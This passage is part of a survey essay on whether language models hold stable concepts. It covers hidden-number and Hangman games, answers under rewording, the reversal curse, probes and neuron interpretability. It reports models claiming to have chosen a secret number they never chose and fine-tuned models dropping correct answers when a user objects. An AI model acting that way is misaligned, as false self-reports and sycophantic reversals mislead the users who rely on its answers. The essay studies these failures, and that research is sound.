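GPT-4o's results in the number game match what this account predicts. The model never contradicted itself, yet the number it named changed on 43% of turns. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits less well. When it played without reasoning, 81% of its number games contained a contradiction, so it was not keeping a set of consistent options open.

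Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes the argument more exact. Suppose a model is told to choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE", and it runs at temperature zero until the user asks for the number. Every run then has the same text up to that point, so the model is in the same state each time. If the temperature is then raised and the answers differ, the difference must have arisen while the model was choosing its answer, so no run had its own secret number before that.

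On this view, the answers from the copies that Luo and colleagues questioned show which item the model favours after reading the latest turn and the question about its choice, not what it believed earlier. A new turn gives the model a new text to continue, so a different answer does not mean that an earlier commitment has changed. Shkolnikov does not claim that models cannot represent a hidden target, and suggests that evidence such as studies of activations could distinguish such a representation from a later report.

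The test of regenerating the last reply needs some care for the same reason. A model that gives 7 a probability of 0.9 will name another number in about one reply out of ten, even though it strongly favours 7. The probabilities are better evidence than a few replies.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, did something close to this. In their game the model has supposedly thought of a number from 1 to 10, and the user asks about one number, such as "Is it 4?" They repeated each of the ten questions 200 times, always from a fresh start. If the model has one number in mind and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" must satisfy

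P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was 0.05 or less. These models answered "no" to nearly every number, including any they might have chosen. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 for the range 1 to 10, close to the correct total of 1. But its sum was 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and only 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the close match was probably an accident. Even a sum of 1 would not prove that a model had chosen a number, since answering "yes" at random one time in ten would also produce it.

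That version of GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of cases, to 6 in 20%, and to 8 in 12.5%. People asked to think of a number also favour 7. The model's strong preference for 7 could easily be mistaken for a secret choice.

### Where a choice could be kept

Shanahan and colleagues note that the problem is easy to fix by having the chatbot write its choice in a monologue that the user does not see, or hide it in code in the visible conversation. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer, so whether they can keep a secret depends partly on whether the software saves that reasoning for the next turn.

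Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that a model cannot reliably host a game of Hangman from the visible transcript alone. Suppose two words, *s* and *s′*, both fit the game so far, and the player guesses a letter that is in *s* but not in *s′*. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret. But a model that sees only the transcript has the same probabilities for its reply in both cases, because the transcript is the same, so it cannot be sure of replying correctly in both.

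They tested this with four open reasoning models. After four turns of a game, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the clues. To pass, a model had to say "yes" to the word it had revealed and "no" to the alternatives. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. Each figure below comes from 50 games.

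| Model | Hangman, transcript only | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, transcript only | Patient, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

Success at Hangman depended almost entirely on access to the earlier reasoning. Access helped less in the patient task, partly because some models revealed the illness, which counted as a failure. Keeping the full reasoning takes up a lot of context, but a short private note was often enough. Qwen3 235B passed every game of Hangman with a note, typically under 100 tokens, that the software prompted it to update each turn.

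Baldelli and colleagues say that chat interfaces generally discard reasoning between turns. They recorded ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini with Gemini 3, and Claude with Sonnet 4.5 failing at Hangman. These were products from late 2025, and practice varies. Anthropic's guide, for instance, describes removing earlier reasoning only for older Claude models. A chatbot's success at Hangman may therefore reveal more about its software than about its concepts.

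A choice might also survive in the saved activations from earlier turns. Models do use these activations, since Feng and Steinhardt changed a model's answers by altering the activations of text it had already read. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs*, a LessWrong post, reports that telling a model to think of a concept makes that concept more prominent in its activations, even in a model with only 270 million weights. In that experiment, though, the concept came from the text of the instruction.

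Apart from rounding differences, a model's weights and the text determine all of its activations, so two runs on the same text cannot hold different choices in their activations. The only random step is sampling tokens, and every sampled token becomes part of the text. If a model picks different words in two conversations with the same opening, the difference must appear in what it writes, either in hidden reasoning or in the wording of a visible reply.

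The text could still determine a choice without stating it. Suppose a model's weights led it to choose "jazz" whenever someone proposed a game of Hangman. It could work out the word afresh on each turn, get "jazz" every time, and never contradict itself. Such a model would have a stable choice with no record of it. The proof by Baldelli and colleagues does not exclude this, because it assumes that the same transcript could go with different secrets. GPT-4o's preference for 7 is a similar tendency, but too weak to keep its answers consistent throughout a game.

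### What an unrecorded choice shows about concepts

Luo and colleagues present their result as evidence that models often lack stable internal representations. This is fair for choices that nobody recorded, but it does not show that the concepts involved are unstable. In one of their illustrations, the model's secret animal changes from an Arctic bear to a panda, while every answer the model has given remains true of both. The model needs to know a good deal about bears and pandas to answer this way, even though the animal it would name has changed.

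People can play the game this way too. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), an article about using twenty questions to teach students how language models work, compares the models' behaviour to a version described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the players secretly agree not to choose a word. Each player may answer as they like, as long as some object still fits all the answers so far. These players clearly have concepts of things like clouds and chairs. Their task is harder than the normal game, because they have to check every answer against all the earlier ones.

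A comment on another LessWrong post, *There is no one there*, compares the model to someone who wakes up with no memory of the previous day. This person reads in a transcript that they thought of a number yesterday, but the transcript doesn't include the number. They could not continue the game honestly, however well they understood numbers.

The contradictions that some models produce are a more serious problem than not having chosen an object, because a model that hasn't chosen one can still keep its answers consistent. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think of an object and then answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of the games. They attribute this mainly to the model not having chosen an object. But when they reminded it of an assigned object at every step, the figure rose only to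 21%. When they also gave it the correct order of all the objects by size, weight and so on, the figure reached 27.5%.

Most of the failures therefore had a cause other than the lack of a recorded choice. A low error rate per question could explain them. If every answer had the same chance of spoiling the game, an error rate of about 0.8% per question would give a success rate of 13.5% over 250 questions, and an error rate of about 0.5% would give 27.5%. Errors this rare look more like occasional mistakes in applying a concept than like the lack of one.

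Wentworth compared a symbol that changes meaning during a proof to the missing object in twenty questions. The cases differ because the proof, like the tarvel conversation, contains a definition that the model could have looked up. In twenty questions, even perfect retrieval would not help, because the conversation contains no object to retrieve.

The model does make one false statement in the game when it claims to have thought of something. A chatbot that says it has a number in mind, when neither its text nor its activations single one out, is hallucinating about itself. GPT-4.1 often avoided this in another of Huang and colleagues' games, which asks the player to think of four numbers and then rearrange them. It declined to continue, saying that the prompt contained no numbers. They count this as an error, but the model described the transcript accurately.

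## Why answers change with wording and under pressure

A model's weights store facts from its training, but a model playing twenty questions has nowhere to store an object that nobody wrote down. Even with facts from its training, a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, or abandon a correct answer because the user objects. Sceptics take this as a sign that no single stored fact produces the answers, only separate responses to separate wordings. Defenders reply that the model has the fact but does not always retrieve it. The third view is that a model can hold a fact more or less firmly, and that firmer facts should survive more rewording and pressure.

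### The same question in other words

Early results supported the sceptics. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its network. They tested BERT and similar models, which fill a gap in a sentence instead of continuing a text. A consistent model should put the same network after "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on". BERT-large, the most consistent model tested, gave matching answers for only 61.1% of such pairs, even though it could choose only from a list of possible answers. The researchers also analysed the models' activations and concluded that the representations were poorly structured and unsuitable for storing knowledge reliably.

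Two other figures from the paper complicate this conclusion. BERT-large was more consistent about facts it got right in at least one wording (65.2%) than about the rest (48.1%), as expected under the third view. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would be perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time, so consistent answers do not prove that a model has stored a fact.

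Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 later models, including GPT-4.1, on factual and mathematical questions. They had a model write paraphrases, discarded any that failed either of two automatic checks for a change in meaning, and turned off random sampling. Rewording usually changed a model's accuracy by no more than five points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. But for up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting answers.

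Some of these changes are milder than a switch from right to wrong. Responses to factual questions were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short answers, GPT-3.5 got 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority across the wordings, yet its grade changed on 21.8% of the questions. At most 15.9% of the questions (the sum of the first two figures) could have changed to or from a correct answer, so at least a quarter of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. Some conflicts also leave the grade unchanged, since two different wrong answers both count as incorrect.

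Faghih and colleagues note that models often answer at least one wording of a question correctly, which they take to suggest that the models have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) interprets such cases similarly, but grants that it is hard to determine directly whether a model knows a fact. The inference is weak if the answer is easy to guess. A model that guessed correctly a quarter of the time would get at least one of eight wordings right in 90% of cases (1 − 0.75⁸) without knowing the answer. Answers to SimpleQA's questions are harder to guess, so a single correct answer there is better evidence of knowledge.

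Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural versions, and found no significant difference in performance in 104 tests on 13 models. This fits the steady averages in the other study. The tests compared overall distributions of performance, so they don't show how often individual answers changed.

### Facts in reverse

Reversing a question causes much larger failures. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. Other facts put the name first in training. When given the description for one of these, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random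 name.

GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real facts. It could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities it was asked about, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked about those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 might have learned in training to withhold information about individuals, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

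This is some of the best evidence against a single stored fact. A model with one record linking Cruise and Pfeiffer should be able to recall the link from either name. But models easily reverse such a fact when it is in the context, so the failure does not extend to the concept of a mother. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this distinction with controlled experiments. It attributes the failures to the left-to-right order in which models learn text, and finds that the failures largely disappear when the training text contains both orders.

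Later models do better. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, when answering without reasoning, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning first reduced the gap from nine points to two. They also found that models can recognise reversed answers in multiple-choice tests, so they describe the reversal curse as a failure of recall and argue that the model does have a link in both directions.

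However, a one-way link would be enough to produce both results. A multiple-choice question that asks for Pfeiffer's son and lists Tom Cruise among the options gives the model both names. The model can then start from Cruise and recall his mother, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning could work similarly if the model proposes a few actors and checks the mother of each.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the activations of models that had overcome the reversal curse. They hid parts of the training sentences so that a model sometimes had to work out the first name from the rest. BERT-Large then answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities, and Gemma-3 4B answered 45.0%. Both scored zero when the training never required them to work out the first name. The activations for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart,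 though they should have been close together if this training had produced one record per fact. A probe also could not distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from that fact to certain other facts, which for Gemma included unrelated ones.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored two entries, one for each direction. The models were small, and a simple probe could have missed a more complicated link between the entries. Still, a sceptic can reasonably argue that models store some facts as more than one entry. This does not make the fact unstable in either direction, and people have one-way memories too. Most of us can recite the alphabet easily but struggle to say it backwards, even though we know the letters.

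### When the mistake stays the same

Mistakes can reveal more about what a model has stored than correct answers can, because guesses vary and learned falsehoods recur.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives an example from Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. The model must choose a drug for a pregnant woman with symptoms that suggest Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its choice when the researchers shuffled the options. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of the same model, chose tetracycline every time, which is wrong because the drug carries known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary accuracy test would score the two errors the same.

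Ganesh and colleagues call such variation *prompt multiplicity*. They tested 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and measured what they call ambiguity:

α = (number of questions on which at least two prompts lead to different choices) / (number of questions)

On Med-HALT, most of the highlighted models had ambiguity of at least 50%, although each model's accuracy varied by well under one percentage point between prompts. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both had about 35% accuracy, but their ambiguity was 60.5% and 31.0%, respectively.

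A question counts as ambiguous if even one prompt produces a different choice, so these figures rise with the number of prompts and do not show that changing the prompt once changes half the answers. If a model departed from its usual answer 5% of the time and the researchers tried 20 prompts, about 64% of the questions would count as ambiguous. Many of the prompts also kept the question's wording and changed only the order of the options or of the worked examples before it. A model that tends to choose the first option could change its answer when the options are reordered without misunderstanding the question.

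To separate the two kinds of error, Ganesh and colleagues called an answer consistent if two randomly chosen prompts had at least an 80% chance of agreeing on it. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, were consistent, whereas a much larger share of those on Med-HALT varied with the prompt. So models seem to have stored many of the misconceptions and to be guessing at many of the medical answers. The sceptic's explanation fits the guesses better than the misconceptions, which look like stable false beliefs.

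Sometimes the cause lies outside the model. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages, accuracy improved, but some errors that had been consistent began to vary. The search software often fetched different passages for different wordings of a question, and the model based its answers on those passages.

In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (2025), Wolfram and Schein used repeated mistakes to study whether GPT-4o has a consistent picture of the world. Its mistakes were consistent across phrasings and even languages, but its answers were often inconsistent when substantially different prompts relied on the same information. In a hypothetical case, a model might always give the same wrong population for a city, in English or in French, but rank that city among others as if it had a different population.

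A habit of wording does not easily explain the agreement between languages, since an English question and its French translation may share few words. The agreement is not conclusive, however, because the training text may contain the same mistake in both languages. The disagreement between tasks is better evidence for the sceptic. It suggests that the model does not draw on a single record whenever a task needs the information, which is why Wolfram and Schein doubt that GPT-4o has one universal model of the world. A defender could answer that some tasks make the record harder to reach. One could decide between these explanations by giving the model the correct figure and checking whether it then ranks the cities properly.

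Models can also answer consistently when there is no fact to know. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. When models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers were versions of "time is a river". Answers to paraphrased requests still had word-for-word overlaps.

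This is evidence that a model's output doesn't change arbitrarily with every change of wording. But it is weak evidence of stable concepts, for much the same reason that GPT-4o's preference for the number 7 is. A model that has read a cliché thousands of times may repeat it however the user phrases the request, whether or not it has a stable concept of time.

### After a model accepts a false answer

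A user who insists on a false answer changes more than the wording, because the false claim becomes part of the context. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested whether models can still give the correct answer after accepting such a claim. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a factual question in two wordings, and continue only if the model answers both correctly.
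2. Press the model to accept a particular false answer over up to four turns, using a contradiction, a confident assertion, repeated insistence and an appeal to authority.
3. Stop when the model first adopts the false answer, and save the conversation.
4. Make separate copies of the conversation, edit the history in some of them, and ask the question again.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, passed the first step on 313 of 1,500 questions and then gave in on 300 of them. When the researchers asked those 300 questions again, it answered 24 correctly in the same conversation and 267 in a new one. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights gave in almost as often, on 62 of 67 questions, but answered all 62 correctly when asked again in the same conversation. Models that give in at similar rates can therefore behave very differently when asked again.

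The repeated questions in this comparison differed in both wording and conversation history, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter test that used the same final question each time. It covered 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had changed its answer under pressure.

| What the model could read before the final question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, including the pressure and its false answer | 16 of 46 |
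| The original question and its own correct answer | 32 of 46 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 of 46 |
| Nothing | 41 of 46 |

Only the difference between the full and the neutral history remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models did not.

The recovery to 42 of 46 is not very surprising, because the conversation could not change the weights and the researchers had selected facts that the model could give in two wordings. Removing the pressure largely restored the conditions in which it had been right. The recovery still shows that the false answer had not lastingly replaced the true one, which supports the defenders. The low score with the full history shows how strongly the surrounding text can override what the model learned in training.

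Models that fail to recover sometimes abstain or hedge instead of repeating the falsehood. In an earlier run with five models and 126 such cases, models given the full history answered correctly in 68 cases, endorsed the false answer in 20, abstained or hedged in 36, and gave some other answer in two. Models also gave the false answer more often when the history stated the false claims as facts (70 of 167 cases) than when it presented them as unverified quotations (13 cases).

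These results depend heavily on the model and the method. Six hosted models, most of them much larger than Llama 3.2 3B, gave in to pressure 87 times in total. They then answered correctly in 79 of those cases in the same conversation and 75 in a new one, so starting a new conversation didn't generally help. Three smaller models also gave in less often under twelve alternative wordings of the pressure than under the standard wording, by 13 to 29 points on average.

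Dutta and colleagues say they did not examine how models store knowledge, and that identifying an internal representation requires separate evidence. A sceptic could accept all their figures and still argue that Llama has only a reliable habit of producing the right answer when the context contains nothing misleading. That habit would have to cover at least two wordings, which makes it more like a stored fact, but behaviour alone cannot rule out the sceptic's explanation.

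A user's correction can be a good reason to change an answer. Dutta and colleagues tried a policy that, after any reversal, asked the question twice in new conversations and kept the answer only if both agreed. This removed the two false answers that had persisted in 200 cases. But on a separate set of 200 genuine corrections, the number of correct answers fell from 163 to zero, because the new conversations also left out the user's evidence.

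### Firm and fragile facts

If stability comes in degrees, we should be able to predict which facts will hold up. But a model that answers a question correctly every time may still change its answer under pressure. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it read that several other speakers favoured Jacob Palis.

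Xu and colleagues suspected that a fact is more secure if the model also knows the facts around it, such as other details of Viana's career. They asked about eight related facts per question on average and combined the results into a score:

S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same rates for the related questions. The study compared the highest-scoring 35% of facts with the lowest-scoring 35%, using only facts the model had always answered correctly. When other speakers in the context misled Qwen3, its accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the high-scoring facts and 28.8 points on the low-scoring ones. For a version trained to reason, the drops were 11.3 and 22.6 points.

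These results fit the third view best, because facts that look equally secure in an ordinary test differ in stability. They also test a prediction of that view that could have turned out false. People's judgements can change in a similar way. Xu and colleagues modelled part of their test on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which some people went along with a group that plainly misjudged the length of a line.

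### Where giving way comes from

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with the user, even when the user is wrong. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) traced it through 13 versions of open models from five families. Some were base models, which have only been pre-trained, and the others had also been fine-tuned in one or more stages.

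The researchers used multiple-choice questions so that they could read the probability of each option. They measured how firmly a model held its answer *a* against a wrong option *x* as

gap = log p(a) − log p(x)

The push of a suggestion is how much it reduces this lead. A push of 3 overturns an answer with a lead of 2 but not one with a lead of 6. So a model that rarely changes its answers may be hard to influence, or it may just start with larger leads. Fine-tuning made the leads roughly two to twenty times as large, usually with little change in accuracy.

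Even base models shifted their answers towards a claim that came before the question, such as "I think the answer is B". A professor's claim influenced them more than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Fine-tuning mostly kept this order of influence, with 196 of 200 comparisons having the same direction before and after. Part of the effect had nothing to do with trust, since merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

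The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Base models largely kept their correct answers. Every fine-tuned model gave them up more often than its base model did at the same level of firmness. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. This tendency was already present after the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Training on people's preferences between answers, which comes next and is often blamed, therefore cannot be the only cause. It weakened the tendency in the Tülu-3 family and strengthened it in OLMo-2.

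The difference from base models is less clear when the user names another answer. In that case, Llama-3.1's base model switched answers on about half the questions, regardless of how strongly it had favored its original answer. The conversation test left out the OLMo-2 base model because it stopped replying with a letter. The main experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion weights that answered without reasoning.

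Even so, this is strong evidence against taking a changed answer as a sign that the model lacks the fact. When the user named an alternative, the fine-tuned OLMo-2 models gave up every one of their firmest correct answers. If they had changed answers because they had nothing definite stored, they should have kept their firmest answers much more often than the others. Yao and colleagues call this behavior compliance rather than a response to evidence, which should depend on how sure the model was beforehand.

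A sceptic can still fairly say that a fact is not fully stable if it stops affecting the model's answers as soon as someone disagrees. But the instability then lies in how the model uses the fact in conversation, and fine-tuning doesn't necessarily produce it to the same degree. When the user named an alternative, Qwen2.5 Instruct changed nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, fewer than its base model did.

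## What has been found inside the models

Wolfram and Schein had to infer from GPT-4o's answers whether it drew on one picture of the world or several. With an open model, researchers can search the activations for the stored concept itself. They have found many small parts of language models that do much the same job in every text. But they have also found that a concept's activations shift with the context, and that in some conversations a model's internal signals for true and false swap.

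### Probes, features and interventions

To build a probe for truth, researchers run a model on statements they know to be true or false, save the activations, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did this mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the activations for the answer. Their probe gives each answer a score

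φ(q, a) = w · h(q, a) + b

where h is the vector of activations for answer *a* to question *q*. Fitting the probe means choosing the direction w and the constant b so that correct answers score higher than incorrect ones.

The probe cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones, even on questions the researchers had not used to fit it. They then placed a short exchange before the questions, in which a user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. After two worked examples, the wrong answers scored higher than the right ones. The probe was probably measuring something closer to "the answer expected here", which matches the truth in ordinary conversation, so additional ordinary questions would not have revealed the difference.

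Even a probe that detects the right property doesn't show that the model uses it, which Harding's conditions require, because later layers may ignore the information. A probe also finds only what the researcher thought to look for. To discover what else the activations encode, many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each vector of activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a long list. The method assumes that models represent concepts by combinations of neurons. In an illustration from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. One early feature, from a very simple model with 512 neurons, stood for God. But autoencoders can score fairly well on the usual measures even when applied to a network with random weights, perhaps because an untrained network preserves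 structure in the text. A feature with a clear label may therefore reflect the text more than anything the model has learned.

Researchers can change a pattern to test whether the model uses it, as Feng and Steinhardt did when they swapped the labels that tied Alice and Bob to their countries. They can also switch off a unit and see what the model can no longer do. In circuit tracing, researchers follow how the parts of a model influence one another as it produces an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

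### Neurons with one main job

A neuron is a unit in the small neural network inside each layer. It computes a number a(x) from the text x, multiplies a vector v by that number, and adds the result, a(x) · v, to the activations passing through the model. The model's weights set v, so only a(x) changes from text to text.

Researchers long thought the responses of individual neurons were too mixed to study, since a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts makes unrelated concepts share neurons. If so, individual neurons would be a poor place to look for stable concepts.

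In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence. The most famous muddled neuron, in an image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

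Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called each side a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He argues that when a neuron seems to respond to unrelated things, it is often because it branched out from one pattern to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

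A stable concept should also survive a change of language. *I Can See Everything*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses decoded to "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". The neuron therefore can't just have been matching the characters in its input. But "pr" is a piece of spelling, so the example shows that a response can carry across languages without showing that a concept does.

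The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says it changes with whether related idioms in two languages count as one job, and with the cutoff for weak activations. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him.

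*I Can See Everything* warns against directly comparing the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata could interpret in 2023, because the earlier figure came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that when he went back to that model and examined a random sample of 500 neurons, he judged that about 70% had one main meaning. Part of the improvement therefore comes from better tools or looser criteria, and part from the change of model.

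In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass of a newer Qwen model. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence comes from the texts to which it responds strongly. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because it used random text for comparison. A description that says "Colorado" will distinguish a passage about Denver from a random passage, even if the neuron responds to mountains. In a harder test, the researchers simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description. The simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons do respond to a mix of things.

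Another approach is to study how a neuron affects the output, regardless of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

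This is good evidence that models have a steady internal vocabulary, but part of the steadiness is built in. Since the weights fix v, a neuron has to add the same vector in every text, though its size can vary and its sign can flip. The finding is that the vector has a recognisable meaning and keeps it when moved. That meaning need not be a concept. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes the name but does not by itself distinguish the apostle from the software. That distinction must come from the combination of neurons that fire with it.

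Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. That supports the defenders' distinction between information a model lacks and information it has but can't retrieve.

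### One concept in several pieces

A model can lack a general concept even if each of its neurons has a single clear job. For example, it could have one neuron for counting bricks and another for counting apples, but no general concept of counting. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce this kind of duplication. They call a representation *fractured* if the information for one concept is split into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts. They call it *entangled* if changing one thing disturbs others that ought to be independent, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also alters the leaves in the background.

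Their main evidence comes from networks far smaller than a language model, each of which draws one picture. Each network takes a point's coordinates, *x* and *y*, and its distance from the centre, and returns the colour at that point. The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, without any fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network to reproduce the skull by conventional gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the output closer to a target. Language models are trained in much the same way.

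The two skulls look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the bred network, the same neurons generate the left and right sides, and changing a single weight can open the mouth without altering the rest of the skull. In the trained copy, the two sides stay separate until the last layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. Matching output is therefore weak evidence that a network represents the skull's symmetry.

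The case for fracture in language models is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues argue by analogy, treating the picture as a small version of everything a language model might say. They also give an example from GPT-3, a model from 2020. In three trials of each question, it always answered that 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers make nine, and that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese make ten. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for stationery and for birds. It may have, but it could also have used the same procedure and made an error triggered by the word "geese", and these six trials cannot distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could test this by switching off the neurons that matter for counting erasers. If that also ruined the counting of geese, the model would have one mechanism for both.

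Training on a single picture also gave the skull network little pressure to learn symmetry. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network is more likely to find a regularity when it is trained on many examples, and they expect the damage mainly where examples are scarce. The skull is therefore a weak guide to what language models learn about common concepts, but the worry is more serious for unusual ones. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that two small language models probably stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries. This is closer to direct evidence, though it concerns facts rather than concepts.

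### Concepts that move with the context

Representations can also differ between texts without being fragmented. The activations for "bird" are different in a sentence about feathers than in one about a pet shop. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured such changes in 23 base models from six families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights.

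In one part of the study, they put words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: *w*", and into five others that drew attention to one aspect of the concept, such as its category, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. For a word *w* and a sentence τ, they defined the displacement as

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

where r is the vector for the word and τ₀ is the neutral sentence. (This φ is a difference between vectors and has nothing to do with the probe's score.) If the context simply added the same vector to every word, all the displacements would be equal. In fact, the most important single direction accounted for only 7–15% of their variation.

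Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and concrete words tended to move in more consistent directions than abstract ones. The correlations were modest, between −0.21 and −0.32 at the depths used for the main conclusions, so most of the variation between words remains unexplained.

Hu and colleagues then asked whether different models arrange concepts in the same way. Their measure, called CKA, starts from a table for each model that lists how similar every pair of items is. If K and L are the tables for two models, then

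CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

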